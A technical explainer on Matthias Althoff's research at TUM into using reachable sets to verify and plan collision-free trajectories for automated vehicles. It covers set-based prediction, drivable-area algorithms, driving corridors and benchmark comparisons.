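# Matthias Althoff's work on planning the motion of automated vehicles with reachable sets

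## From checking a plan to making one

Motion planning software determines where an automated vehicle will drive over the next few seconds, and how fast. It uses a map, a route and an estimate of the surrounding traffic to produce a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to every point. Matthias Althoff, professor of cyber-physical systems at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), is known for methods for proving a trajectory safe before the vehicle drives it. His group has since used the same mathematics to find the trajectory as well.

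Matthias Althoff took his doctorate in Munich in 2010, spent two years at Carnegie Mellon University and has held his chair since 2013, according to his TUM profile, *Prof. Dr. Matthias Althoff*. Most of his research concerns formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for guaranteeing that a system combining computing with physical motion behaves correctly. "Testing alone is not enough to validate an autonomous car," he told the TUM magazine Faszination Forschung in *Looking into the Future* (2022). He said a car would have to drive about 440 million kilometres before anyone could be 95% certain that it drives as reliably as a human, and even then it would have missed most of the situations that traffic can produce. A proof covers infinitely many situations at once, but only those that fit its assumptions. EDGAR, his group's research car, generates several possible motions and executes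 only those it has proved safe, according to a film described in MCML's *Autonomous Driving* (2025).

### Why the search is hard

Planners describe the automated vehicle, or ego vehicle, by its state, the numbers that describe its situation at one moment. Even a simple model needs two numbers for position and two for velocity, lengthwise and sideways. Time matters too because the obstacles move, so Söntges and Althoff count five dimensions to search in *Computing the Drivable Area of Autonomous Road Vehicles in Dynamic Road Scenes*. Many planners pick sample states, join them with short trajectories and look for a route through the resulting graph. The graph grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten values in each of the five give 100,000 combinations, and twenty give 3.2 million. Choosing the path first and the speed afterwards makes the problem smaller, but it can rule out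 good solutions in moving traffic because whether a path is free depends on when the car gets there.

Obstacles add another difficulty because they divide the possible trajectories into separate groups, which mathematicians call homotopy classes. In *Using Reachable Sets for Trajectory Planning of Automated Vehicles*, Manzinger, Pek and Althoff give the example of a car approaching a construction site and a pedestrian. The car can stay behind the site, pass it on the left or pass it on the right, but a path on the left cannot be gradually bent into one on the right without crossing the roadworks. A planner that improves a trajectory by small adjustments therefore tends to stay in the group where it began, even if another group contains a better solution. Trying every group soon becomes impractical, because α options at each of σ obstacles can give up to α to the power σ combinations, or 243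 for three options and five obstacles. Many combinations contain no drivable trajectory, and finding out which ones do is an NP-complete problem, for which no known method is fast in every case.

### What a car can reach

Suppose the car approaches the construction site at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate by at most 8 m/s². One second later, it has travelled between 6 and 14 metres and its speed is between 2 and 18 m/s, but not every combination of distance and speed is possible. A car that has covered 14 metres must have accelerated at the maximum rate throughout and is travelling at 18 m/s, while a car that has covered 10 metres may be travelling at anything from about 6.7 to 13.3 m/s. All the possible combinations, together with the matching sideways positions and speeds, form the reachable set at one second.

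For the ego vehicle, Althoff's group keeps only the states that the car can reach without a collision. Manzinger and her co-authors define the set step by step:

R(k+1) = { Ax + Bu : x ∈ R(k), u ∈ U, Ax + Bu ∉ F(k+1) }

Here R(k) is the reachable set at time step k, U is the set of accelerations the car can command, and the matrices A and B turn a state and an acceleration into the next state. F(k+1) is the set of forbidden states, where the car's body would overlap an obstacle or leave the road. The new states must also respect limits such as the maximum speed. The drivable area consists of the positions in the reachable set, without the velocities. In the example, it begins as a single patch of road in front of the car. A few seconds later it may have spread into a patch before the construction site and a strip on either side of the site. The velocities still matter for the computation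 because the car may be able to reach a spot close to the barrier only if it arrives slowly.

### What others might do

The forbidden states depend on where other road users will be, which is not known in advance. Althoff therefore computes reachable sets for them too, a method called set-based prediction. The ego vehicle can choose among the states in its own set but has no influence over what the others choose, so a safe plan has to avoid every position they could occupy.

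The usual alternatives forecast one likely path, a handful of paths, or a probability for each position. In *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, Althoff and Magdici object that none of these generally supports a guarantee, because infinitely many other paths remain possible and a computed collision probability of zero does not in general mean that no collision can happen. They instead enclose all the possible paths. When they compared the result with recorded traffic, they found no vehicle that left its predicted region. This is good evidence for the limits they chose, though it covers only what the recorded drivers happened to do.

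Those limits come partly from physics and partly from traffic law. If another car can accelerate by at most a in any direction, then after t seconds it lies within a circle of radius ½at² around the point it would have reached at constant velocity. If a is 10 m/s², the radius is 5 metres after one second and 45 metres after three. Traffic rules shrink this region by forbidding cars to reverse in a lane, enter a lane meant for the opposite direction, or speed beyond a chosen margin. *SPOT*, by Koschi and Althoff, presents an open-source tool of the same name that predicts the region on arbitrary road networks, typically in less than 1% of the time span the prediction covers. When the tool detects that a driver has broken a rule, it stops assuming that the driver will follow that rule, which enlarges the predicted region.

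The larger the regions that other road users are predicted to occupy, the less drivable area remains for the ego vehicle. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) raises the standard objection that formal predictions guarantee safety but tend to be overly conservative and leave a planner too little room. Althoff and Magdici had already accepted that the regions grow quickly, so they make a long-term plan against the likely behaviour of others and prove safety only for its first part, followed by a manoeuvre into a safe state. This only eases the problem, because in dense traffic the regions predicted over even a short time can fill most of the road.

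### Checking a finished plan

In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), Althoff and Dolan use reachable sets to check an existing plan. Their method takes a trajectory from any planner and determines, while the car is moving, whether following it is safe. The ego vehicle's reachable set is a tube around the planned trajectory that contains every deviation that sensor noise, gusts of wind or broken tarmac can cause. Because the plan is fixed, this tube is much narrower than a drivable area.

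Althoff and Dolan show why a fixed safety margin, though simpler, works poorly. A car can stray more than a metre from its reference in a hard evasive manoeuvre, while a slow passage between parked cars may be too narrow for even a smaller margin. The computed tube widens and narrows with the manoeuvre. The program then adds the car's dimensions and checks, for each short time interval, whether the result overlaps the regions that other road users could occupy. If it never does and the car stays on the road, the plan is safe.

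Each plan must also end with a stop in a safe place. Otherwise it might end in an inevitable collision state, from which every possible manoeuvre leads to a crash. When a new plan fails the check, the car keeps following the last plan that passed, including its stop.

This guarantees legal safety, meaning that the automated car does not cause a collision. It can still be in a collision, for instance when another driver hits it from behind in a traffic jam. The guarantee holds only if the sensors detect every relevant road user, the models and their error bounds cover what the real vehicles do, and others obey the traffic rules until the car observes a violation.

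Althoff and Dolan tried the method on a converted Cadillac at a former steelworks in Pittsburgh. The car drove the same double lane change 27 times at 7.5 m/s, about half of them over potholes and loose tarmac. The obstacle it swerved around and the two other vehicles existed only in software, so the trial tested the vehicle model and the computation but not the perception of real traffic. The manoeuvre passed the check when the second vehicle was far enough away but failed when that vehicle was 25 metres closer. The car then had to fall back on a plan it had already verified, which ended in a stop behind the obstacle.

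Computing the ego vehicle's set for a 7.5-second manoeuvre took 4.2 seconds on a laptop. That is fast enough for an ordinary lane change but far too slow for a child stepping into the street, where Althoff and Dolan put the time available at about a tenth of a second. The proof also would not cover a small share of measurements, because its error bounds for position and heading contain 99.7% of the readings if the noise follows a normal distribution.

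### Computing the set first

This kind of check gives only a yes or a no. After a no, the planner must propose another candidate, and in a tight spot it may keep proposing bad ones until the car can only brake. Söntges and Althoff instead first compute the states that the ego vehicle can reach without a collision, and the planner then searches for a trajectory only among those. This narrower search misses no collision-free trajectory as long as the computed set contains them all.

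Obstacles of arbitrary shape cut the exact reachable set into forms too complicated to compute, so a program has to approximate it. Relaxing the limits on the vehicle gives an over-approximation, which is guaranteed to contain the exact set. Tightening them gives an under-approximation, which is guaranteed to lie inside it. Söntges and Althoff relax the limits: they treat the car as a point that can accelerate in any direction, and they give it a body no larger than a disc that fits inside the real one. A real car can do less than this idealised one, so the computed set contains everything the real car can reach.

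Söntges and Althoff explain in *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems* that the two kinds of approximation settle different questions. If an over-approximation is empty, no evasive manoeuvre exists. If it is not empty, one may or may not exist, because the car might not be able to reach any of the states in it without a collision. The car can certainly reach any state in an under-approximation without a collision, but an empty under-approximation does not show whether an evasive manoeuvre exists.

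In one of their simulated scenes, a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly while another approaches in the opposite lane. After three seconds the over-approximation contains only states that belong to braking, so braking is the only manoeuvre that may still be possible. Even this can be useful to an emergency braking system, which should leave the driver in control for as long as a collision can be avoided. A system that tests a few sample manoeuvres and finds them all blocked may have overlooked one that works, whereas an empty over-approximation shows that none exists.

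An empty result is a proof only for the traffic forecast used in the computation. If the forecast is set-based, an empty result means that no single trajectory avoids everything other road users might do. They may well do something harmless, so the result does not prove that a crash will happen.

The earlier check is still needed when a planner works inside the reachable set. Manzinger and her co-authors plan with simplified models of the car and an accurate approximation of the reachable set, which need not be consistently too large or consistently too small. They refer readers to separate verification methods for a formal proof that covers control disturbances and modelling errors.

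The group hoped the new order would make planning faster in dangerous situations. The final report of its German Research Foundation (DFG) project, *Co-design of Reachability Analysis and Trajectory Planning for Collision Avoidance Systems*, states that ordinary planners take longer as a situation becomes more dangerous. Danger shrinks the space of possible solutions, so a planner that searches by trying candidates needs more attempts to find one. A reachable set takes less time to compute as it shrinks, because there is less of it to carry forward from one time step to the next. The report describes the result as the first collision-free planner whose computing time falls in critical situations, and adds that all other planners would fail in them. That last claim is sweeping, and the group's journal paper states more cautiously that computing time "typically" decreases as situations become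 more complex.

Researchers need a common set of test cases to check these claims. Most of the group's test cases come from CommonRoad, an open collection that Althoff, Koschi and Manzinger introduced in the paper *CommonRoad*. Each benchmark combines a traffic scenario, a vehicle model and a cost function under one identifier, so other researchers can repeat the experiment exactly. Some scenarios are recordings of real traffic, but the group built others by hand because most recorded traffic is not dangerous enough to challenge a planner.

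## Computing the drivable area

In 2018 Söntges and Althoff published the algorithm that several of the group's later tools build on. It takes the ego vehicle's current state, the road boundaries and a traffic prediction, and computes the vehicle's reachable set at short intervals up to about three seconds ahead. It works with any kind of prediction that lets a program determine whether a given rectangle of road is free at a given moment.

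### The car as a point

A realistic vehicle model includes the heading, the steering angle and the forces on the tyres, which makes its reachable set slow to compute. Söntges and Althoff instead use a point mass with a position and a speed in each of two directions, and separate limits on speed and acceleration for each direction. Unlike a car, the point mass can slide sideways from a standstill and, in one of their examples, reverse at 30 m/s. With a limit of 10 m/s² in each direction, it can also brake and swerve at full strength together, a combined 14.1 m/s², whereas a car's tyres must divide their grip between the two. This extra freedom only enlarges the reachable set, provided that the limits are at least as high as the real car's.

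The disc that represents the car's body has the same effect. In the examples it is 1.8 metres across, which is about the width of a car but much less than its length. The disc therefore fits through gaps where a corner of a turning car would hit something.

Because the limits are separate, the program can treat lengthwise and sideways motion as two smaller problems. Take a car travelling at 20 m/s that can accelerate or brake at up to 10 m/s². After one second, it has moved 15 to 25 metres and is travelling at 10 to 30 m/s. To have moved exactly 20 metres and be going as fast as possible, it must brake fully for 0.29 seconds and then accelerate fully for 0.71, which brings it to about 24.1 m/s. Accelerating for 0.29 seconds and then braking for 0.71 gives the lowest speed at that distance, about 15.9 m/s, and any speed in between is also possible. Repeating the calculation for every other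 reachable distance gives a lens-shaped region in a diagram of position against speed.

Curved edges are awkward to compute with, so the program encloses the lens in a polygon whose sides touch it at a few points. With the three points per curve that Söntges and Althoff draw, the polygon includes speeds from 15 to 25 m/s at the 20-metre mark. Shorter time steps reduce the error. For the 0.15-second steps in their experiments, it is about 0.13 m/s at either end of the speed range.

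### One step of the algorithm

The program stores the reachable set as a collection of base sets. Each one pairs a polygon of position and speed lengthwise with another sideways, so that seen from above it covers a rectangle of road. General-purpose tools for reachability analysis usually work with a single convex shape, meaning one without dents or holes. That does not suit a road with obstacles, where the free space may have holes or fall into separate parts. A patchwork of rectangles can surround an obstacle. For each time step the program goes through the same sequence:

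1. It moves every base set forward, ignoring obstacles. Each state travels on at its own speed, and the program adds the polygon of changes that the available acceleration could make. It then cuts off any speeds beyond the limits.
2. It takes the rectangle of road under each base set, enlarges it to the lines of a half-metre grid and merges overlapping rectangles into larger areas. Without the grid, slightly displaced edges would give these areas a great many corners.
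3. It cuts the merged areas into rectangles that do not overlap.
4. It compares each rectangle with the obstacles. If the two intersect, it halves the rectangle across its longer side and checks both halves. It keeps the free ones and goes on halving the rest until they are smaller across than the disc's radius. Any that still intersect an obstacle it discards, because the disc would overlap the obstacle from anywhere inside so small a rectangle.
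5. It attaches velocities to the rectangles that remain. For each one it finds the base sets from the first step that overlap it, keeps the parts of their polygons that lie inside, and draws the smallest convex polygon around those parts. It does this once lengthwise and once sideways.
6. It records in a graph which of the old base sets lead to which new ones.

The computation keeps every reachable state but adds some unreachable ones. The grid moves edges outwards, and the convex polygons fill in gaps between the possible speeds. Treating the two directions separately also discards information about which speeds occur together. If the car can reach a rectangle either fast while drifting left or slowly while drifting right, the base set also contains the state of moving fast while drifting right.

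The program also introduces error by checking for collisions only at the end of each step. If two cars approach each other, each at 30 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 9 metres, about two car lengths, in 0.15 seconds. The set may therefore include a state that the ego vehicle could reach only by driving through the other car. All these errors enlarge the set, so they cannot produce a false proof that no trajectory exists, but they can lead a planner into dead ends.

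### States that are already lost

A state can be free of collisions now and still be an inevitable collision state. The car may be a metre from a wall, for example, and travelling at 20 m/s. Söntges and Althoff remove many such states with a simple test. Suppose a wall stands 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at speed v. If the car brakes at 10 m/s², it has covered vt − 5t² metres after t seconds. The program discards the state if

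v·t > 30 + 5t²

because even full braking would then put the car beyond the wall. At 25 m/s the test passes after one second, where it compares 25 with 35, and just passes after two, where both sides equal 50. After 2.5 seconds it compares 62.5 with 61.25 and fails. This agrees with the stopping distance of 31.25 metres, which is slightly more than the car has.

The program must apply the test at many different times. After three seconds the two sides are equal again, at 75, because the formula keeps applying the braking deceleration after the car has stopped, which moves the car backwards out of the wall. A program that checked only at one, two and three seconds would therefore keep a state from which the car cannot stop in time. With steps of 0.15 seconds, the program detects the collision at 2.1 seconds.

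Traffic seldom has a single wall to test against, so the algorithm runs twice. After the first run, it draws one rectangle around the drivable area at each time step. Every collision-free trajectory must pass through all these rectangles. During the second run, the algorithm removes any state from which the car cannot reach at least one of the later rectangles. It can also delete base sets that are dead ends in the graph. The drivable area shrinks most at the early time steps, because more rectangles lie ahead of them.

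Once the area has split, for instance into a part behind a lorry and a part in front of it, a rectangle around the whole area constrains little because it also covers the lorry. The second run removes more if a planner has already chosen a goal, such as the road in front of the lorry, because the program can then keep only the base sets that lead to the goal and draw its rectangles around those. Some inevitable collision states will remain, because finding them all would take another reachability analysis as hard as the original.

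### Three scenes on a laptop

Söntges and Althoff tested the algorithm on three scenes with a C++ program on one core of a 2.6 GHz Core i5 processor. In the first, the ego vehicle follows a car on a two-lane road while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The ego vehicle can accelerate at up to 10 m/s² in each direction. The other two cars are assumed to stay in their lanes but can brake or accelerate just as hard. Over three seconds, the drivable area splits into a part for braking and a part for overtaking. Computing it took 1,447 base sets and about 75 milliseconds, one fortieth of the time it covers. A second run, with the road ahead of the slower car as its goal, narrowed the area further. The result clearly shows the narrow passage that the ego vehicle must use to overtake, so a planner could aim for it first.

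The second scene is a highway where every other car is predicted to stay in its lane and brake. When the ego vehicle started at 35 m/s, computing its reachable set took 1,074 base sets and 50 milliseconds. When it started at 43 m/s from the same position, the computation took 362 base sets and 20 milliseconds, and the set was empty at three seconds. The group had hoped for this pattern, but the evidence here is a single pair of runs.

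Söntges and Althoff also grew a tree of randomly sampled trajectories to judge how much larger these sets were than the exact reachable set. The point mass can reach every state in the tree, so the tree is an under-approximation, and the exact set lies between it and the computed set. They show the comparison in drawings but do not quantify the gap. Because the tree uses the same point mass, it cannot show how far the computed set exceeds what a real car could do.

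In the third scene, the result depends strongly on the prediction. If three surrounding cars are assumed to continue at constant speed, the ego vehicle can stay in its lane or move into the lane on either side. A set-based prediction includes the possibility that one of those cars merges into the middle lane and blocks it, so the ego vehicle can only move into the right-hand lane.

### What an empty set proves

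When the set became empty at 43 m/s, Söntges and Althoff concluded that no evasive manoeuvre existed for the given traffic prediction. That conclusion also depends on their safety margins and acceleration limit. They added a margin in front of and behind every other car, so a trajectory that enters a margin without touching anything may still exist. They also limited sideways acceleration to 3 m/s², and most cars can swerve harder than that on a dry road, though they do recommend high acceleration limits for emergencies. An emergency system that acts on an empty set would need to use the car's true physical limits and no margins.

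A set-based prediction does not depend on one guess about the traffic, but it makes the drivable area more likely to be empty. The merging car in the third scene can either stay in its lane or move over, but the prediction blocks the space for both. The ego vehicle might therefore still avoid a collision by waiting a moment and reacting, even when its drivable area is empty. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) computes a separate drivable area for each predicted behaviour, so that the plan can branch. This leaves the vehicle more room, but it accounts only for the behaviours that were predicted.

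A nonempty reachable set proves less than an empty one, and recent work does not always observe this distinction. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses reachable sets to check driving decisions proposed by a large language model. The model ranks up to three actions, and the program computes the states the car can reach while carrying out each one. In a town scene where the user had asked the model to "drive faster", its first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane. The set for that action became empty after 2.4 seconds, when the predicted position of the vehicle ahead covered all of it. The second choice also failed. The third, slowing down in the same lane, left a set in which a planner found a trajectory. Safety checks took 0.033 seconds on average, compared with 0.67 seconds for the faster of two language models to decide.

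If an action's reachable set becomes empty, rejecting the action is sound under the prediction. Lin and his co-authors also call an action verified as safe if its set never becomes empty. But they over-approximate the set by modeling the car as a point mass, so the real car may have no trajectory inside it. A separate fail-safe trajectory has to cover that case.

Lin and colleagues ran 30 simulated highway trials in each of three traffic settings. When they left traffic rules out of the check and predicted only the most likely behaviour of other road users, the car completed between 73% and 83% of the trials without a collision. With set-based prediction, it completed all the trials without a collision.

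When traffic rules are included, an empty set can also mean that the car has no lawful options. In *Specification-Compliant Reachability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles Using On-the-Fly Model Checking*, Lercher and Althoff remove states that break a formal rule while computing the set. In the town scene, the set for slowing down was not empty even under set-based prediction. It became empty when Lin and his co-authors added German rules on safe distance, abrupt braking and speed, because the car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. The car could still brake to a standstill, but not within these rules.

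### Three uses

Söntges and Althoff propose the drivable area for three purposes. The most direct is to keep a planner from searching where no solution exists. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) applies this to plans that break a traffic rule. The program stops working on a repair as soon as the corresponding set is empty. The second purpose is to trigger emergency braking once no evasive manoeuvre remains, which requires the realistic limits described above.

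The third is to measure risk. A drivable area that is small, or narrows sharply at some moment, suggests a dangerous situation. Söntges and Althoff also suggest computing the area for several levels of probability in the traffic prediction, to find the level at which a collision becomes unavoidable. They did not test either measure against accidents or near misses.

The size of the drivable area also doesn't reflect how risk varies within it, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR*. They estimate how likely other vehicles are to be at each position and remove the high-risk parts before planning. The remaining set is a better guide to comfortable driving, but it no longer contains every collision-free trajectory, so one may still exist even if the set is empty.

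### Computing part of the set in advance

Huang and colleagues list memory and computing time among the remaining problems of reachable sets. In *A Multi-Step Approach to Accelerate the Computation of Reachable Sets*, Klischat and Althoff reduce computing time by using more memory. The 2018 algorithm repeats much of the same computation on every run, because the point mass always responds to acceleration in the same way. Klischat and Althoff therefore compute the reachable set once for an empty road and a car at rest, divide the positions into half-metre cells, and store which cells the car can reach from which others.

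On the road, the program shifts this stored graph to match the car's actual position and speed. It then deletes the cells that obstacles cover and those that the car can no longer reach from any remaining cell. A backward pass removes the cells from which the car cannot continue to another remaining cell, which eliminates many inevitable collision states.

Rounding the set up to whole cells at each step introduces a new error, which builds up over 30 steps. Klischat and Althoff therefore also store links that span several steps. A cell stays in the set only if the car can reach it both from the previous step and directly from earlier ones, and each direct link contains the rounding error only once. In their large comparison, the program checked seven earlier steps in addition to the previous one.

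Irani Liu, Würsching and colleagues, in *CommonRoad-Reach*, put both methods into one open-source toolbox in 2022 and timed them again. Both teams used laptops and scenarios from the CommonRoad collection:

| Test | Time covered | 2018 method | Stored graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klischat and Althoff, 339 scenarios, median | 3.4 s | 170 ms | 37 ms |
| Same scenarios, longest run | 3.4 s | 340 ms | 250 ms |
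| Irani Liu and colleagues, 100 scenarios, fixed axes, average | 3.0 s | 378 ms | 227 ms |
| Same scenarios, axes along the road, average | 3.0 s | 53 ms | 26 ms |

The stored graph was more than four times as fast in the median case, but only about a quarter faster in the longest run. The longest run matters more for a car that needs an answer in time, because at 30 m/s it travels 7.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. In the toolbox, the stored graph is about twice as fast. Aligning the axes with the road speeds up the computation more, but mainly because the toolbox then assumes gentler driving, with sideways acceleration limited to 2 m/s² instead of 6 and no reversing. The resulting set is smaller and leaves out hard swerves.

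Klischat and Althoff's trial has a similar limitation. They limited acceleration to 5 m/s² and modelled the ego vehicle as a disc 2.5 metres across, which is wider than an ordinary car. Both methods used these values, so the comparison of their speed is fair, but neither set would be a true over-approximation for an ordinary car in an emergency.

The stored graph took 134 minutes to compute and takes up 173 megabytes. It fixes the car's limits in advance, whereas the 2018 method can lower the speed limit before a bend or change the permitted acceleration from one step to the next. Neither method is always more accurate. The graph accounts for the limit on combined braking and swerving, so its set is smaller in some places, but it stores speeds only coarsely, so its set is larger in others.

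*Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) also simplifies the problem, by computing the reachable set only lengthwise along each lane and treating a lane change as a jump from one lane to the next. This avoids using axes laid along a reference path, which can become inaccurate when the car strays far from the path, but it describes the car's sideways position only by its lane. On 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, the method ran in real time and made the planners that used it considerably faster.

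The toolbox has remained in use, and Lin and his co-authors ran their checks with it. CommonRoad distributes it as a Python package, and the most recently listed version, 2025.2.1, still includes both methods. The package also sorts the base sets into driving corridors for a trajectory planner.

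## Planning a trajectory inside the drivable area

The drivable area contains every position the car can reach at a given moment, but the car has to follow a single trajectory. The area may consist of two separate parts at one time step and four at the next, and from some of those parts the car cannot reach any of the drivable area at later steps. In 2021 Manzinger and colleagues published a planner that first selects a driving corridor, a sequence over time of connected parts of the drivable area. It then computes the best trajectory inside that corridor.

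### Where corridors come from

Earlier motion planners already relied on driving corridors. In their 2017 paper *Computing Possible Driving Corridors for Automated Vehicles*, Söntges and Althoff obtained them from the reachable set, which they sorted by manoeuvre. They draw an imaginary line from each obstacle to the edge of the road, and the line moves with the obstacle. The program records a letter whenever the ego vehicle crosses a line and deletes it if the vehicle crosses back. Motions with the same sequence of letters belong to the same corridor. In one example, the ego vehicle approaches a slower car while another comes towards it in the opposite lane. The program found three corridors over 12.5 seconds: overtaking before the oncoming car arrives, overtaking after it has passed, and staying behind.

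These sets are over-approximations, so an empty corridor means that the manoeuvre is impossible under the traffic prediction. In a scene from recorded motorway traffic, the program used this test to rule out one of three gaps in the neighbouring lane. Sorting the sets into corridors is less exact. The program decides whether the car has crossed an obstacle's line by drawing a straight line between the midpoints of two successive base sets, although some states in those sets may cross it and others may not. The proof of impossibility is therefore stronger when all the corridors are empty than when only one is.

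Söntges and Althoff recommended large corridors because these leave more room to improve the trajectory and tolerate more deviation from the traffic prediction. They left the trajectory planner for later work.

### Building the corridors

The 2021 planner does not use the letters. It computes the reachable set in coordinates that follow the road, with one axis along a reference path, such as the centre of a lane, and the other at right angles to it. These coordinates let the program enforce a speed limit and forbid reversing.

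The search for corridors begins at the last time step, where the algorithm groups touching rectangles of the drivable area into connected parts. For each part, it finds the rectangles one step earlier that lead there, groups those in the same way, and continues back to the car's present position. Each complete chain of parts is a corridor. Working backwards leaves out dead ends, because a part with no continuation never enters a chain. The user can also restrict the last step, for example to states in which the car has stopped in a safe place.

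Manzinger and colleagues then rank the corridors by their area summed over all time steps and try the largest first, though the method allows any other criterion.

### Speed first, then steering

The trajectory itself comes from convex optimisation, which means minimising a cost in a class of problems where any local minimum is the global one. Solvers for such problems are fast and reliable. Avoiding an obstacle does not normally fit this class, because the car may pass on the left or on the right but not in between. A corridor removes the difficulty. Each of its parts is connected, so its extent along the road is a single unbroken interval, and the planner only has to keep the car's position s within that interval at every time step k:

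s_min(k) ≤ s(k) ≤ s_max(k)

The planner first optimises the lengthwise motion as if the car followed the reference path exactly. It penalises hard acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and any departure from the desired speed. The result fixes how far along the road the car will be at each moment.

A connected part can still have a hole with an obstacle in it, so the side on which the car passes may be undecided. The planner therefore keeps only the corridor's rectangles that contain the planned lengthwise position. If an obstacle is there, the free spaces to its left and right are now separate. The planner traces these pieces backwards to get narrower corridors, each with one passing side for each obstacle. It then takes the largest corridor and optimises the steering within it to keep the car close to the reference path and avoid abrupt steering.

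If no steering solution exists, the planner tries the next of these narrower corridors. When none are left, it returns to the next lengthwise corridor and starts again. If every corridor fails, the car uses its fail-safe trajectory.

Planning in this order can miss solutions because the planner computes only one speed profile for each lengthwise corridor. If the car would reach a gap too fast to steer through it, the planner does not try the same corridor again at a lower speed.

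### A different approximation

The 2018 algorithm kept every position that might be free, so that an empty set would prove that no collision-free trajectory exists. A planner has to remove every position that might not be free, because it will send the car to the positions that remain. Manzinger and colleagues therefore cover the car with three circles, centred on the rear axle, the front axle and the point halfway between them. They assume that the car points along the road and remove every position from which one of the circles could touch an obstacle. The optimisation can then use the edges of the remaining area directly as limits.

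They also set the limits on speed and acceleration cautiously, because a point mass in road coordinates could otherwise take a bend at any speed. These choices make the computed set smaller than the true one, although other steps, such as drawing convex polygons around the possible speeds, still make it larger. An empty set no longer proves that no manoeuvre exists, because the program may have closed a gap the car could just fit through.

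### Comparisons with other planners

Manzinger and colleagues first compared their planner with one that samples trajectories. The sampling planner draws smooth curves from the car's current state to a grid of possible end states, then discards every curve that is undrivable or causes a collision. In the test scene, the car had to swerve around a pedestrian. The grid combined 49 durations, 9 sideways positions and 9 speeds into 3,969 trajectories, of which 2 were usable.

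The team then required 20 centimetres of clearance from the pedestrian, and none of the 3,969 trajectories worked. They reduced the speed steps from 1.5 to 0.2 m/s before the planner found a solution. This took 26,901 trajectories, of which one was usable, and raised the computing time from 3.2 to 20.8 seconds. The corridor planner needed 0.078 seconds without the clearance requirement and 0.076 seconds with it.

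The gap is large, but the comparison rests on one scene and a simple sampling strategy. The sampled sideways positions stayed a metre apart throughout, and a finer spacing might have found a solution sooner. Manzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling could look naive, but argue that adapting it to each traffic situation is difficult and prone to error.

They also compared the corridor planner with one based on mixed-integer optimisation, which represents each choice of which side to pass on as a yes-or-no variable and solves for the choices and the trajectory together. They generated 50 random scenes for each number of stationary obstacles from one to ten. The mixed-integer planner had the lower median computation time with up to four obstacles, and the corridor planner had the lower median with more than four. The medians were close, but the mixed-integer planner's times varied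 much more from scene to scene, which matters because a car must have a trajectory by a deadline. The comparison includes only scenes that both planners solved, so it does not measure how often either one fails.

A longer test used traffic recorded on a German motorway. The ego vehicle had to cross from the far left lane to an exit, planning six seconds ahead and replanning every 0.4 seconds. Computing the reachable set took a median of 131 milliseconds, and computing the corridors and trajectories took 154. The total of about 285 milliseconds is within the 400 available, but since these are medians, the slowest cycles may have exceeded that limit. The team assumed that other drivers would stay in their lanes and change speed only slightly, which left the ego vehicle more room than a full set-based prediction would have.

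They also ran the method in a BMW 7 Series, on a two-lane road with a stationary obstacle and a simulated pedestrian. The planner found two options, stopping before the pedestrian or swerving around both. The car swerved, and the team compared its measured speed and curvature with the plan. This is useful evidence that the simplified models produce drivable trajectories, but it covers only one type of manoeuvre.

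### Do harder scenes take less time?

The group's most striking claim is that planning gets faster as traffic gets more dangerous. To test it, Manzinger and colleagues took a motorway scene with 29 other vehicles and raised the ego vehicle's initial speed in eight steps. They computed the reachable set over five seconds, 20 times at each speed. Four of the nine speeds show the pattern:

| Initial speed | Median time | Base sets | Reduction in drivable area |
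|---|---|---|---|
| 16.79 m/s | 74.76 ms | 2,025 | 0% |
| 20.99 m/s | 58.90 ms | 1,561 | 27% |
| 25.19 m/s | 37.79 ms | 899 | 59% |
| 27.99 m/s | 27.19 ms | 535 | 75% |

The program does the same operations for every base set, so fewer base sets mean less computation. All nine median times are within about a millisecond of 10 milliseconds plus 0.032 milliseconds per base set.

A more dangerous situation can have more base sets, even though the free area is smaller. An empty stretch of road can be one rectangle, but one obstacle in the middle leaves at least four rectangles around it, and ten scattered obstacles can leave about thirty. The number of corridors can grow even faster. If the drivable area splits around an obstacle and rejoins ten times in a row, there are 1,024 ways through. The program can stop after a time limit or a maximum number of corridors, but it may then miss the one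 that works.

Later measurements support this more limited reading. In *Computation of Solution Spaces for Optimization-Based Trajectory Planning*, Schäfer, Manzinger and Althoff (2023) timed their program on 30 motorway scenes with up to 57 obstacles. The median times changed only slightly with the number of obstacles, which is good for dense traffic but not a decrease. The times in the table also cover only computing the reachable set. A planner that has to try several corridors before one works will lose some of the time it saved.

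### Removing the simplifications

Planning speed and steering separately keeps the optimisation convex, but it requires approximations. The model assumes that the car's heading stays close to the direction of the road and that the car's distance from the reference path is small compared with the radius of the bend. On a bend with a radius of 15 metres, a car 3 metres inside the path advances along it 25% faster than the model predicts.

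Schäfer and colleagues plan motion along and across the road together, using a model that includes the car's steering geometry. They build corridors in which the free space across the road is a single interval at every point along it. Each corridor determines on which side the car passes each obstacle, without fixing the car's speed first. Because a corridor can have a jagged outline, they cover everything outside it with at most eight polygons that the trajectory must avoid. The optimization problem is no longer convex, so the solver starts from an initial guess and solves a series of convex approximations.

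In a scene with one stationary and one moving obstacle, an existing optimiser used without the corridors found a trajectory when the moving obstacle travelled at 10 to 15 m/s but got stuck at 16 to 20 m/s. With the corridors, it found a trajectory in every corridor at all of these speeds.

The program produced 138 corridors for the 30 motorway scenes, and Schäfer and colleagues tried three desired speeds in each. An initial guess based on the corridor led to a trajectory in 83% of these cases, compared with 77% for a guess in which the car neither steers nor accelerates. Every scene had at least one solution. Some attempts failed because the car could not drive the corridor at all, and they suggest testing for this before optimisation. The optimisation took 347 milliseconds on average with the corridor-based guess. Their planner represents the car as a single disc, so it lacks the full-length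 collision model of 2021.

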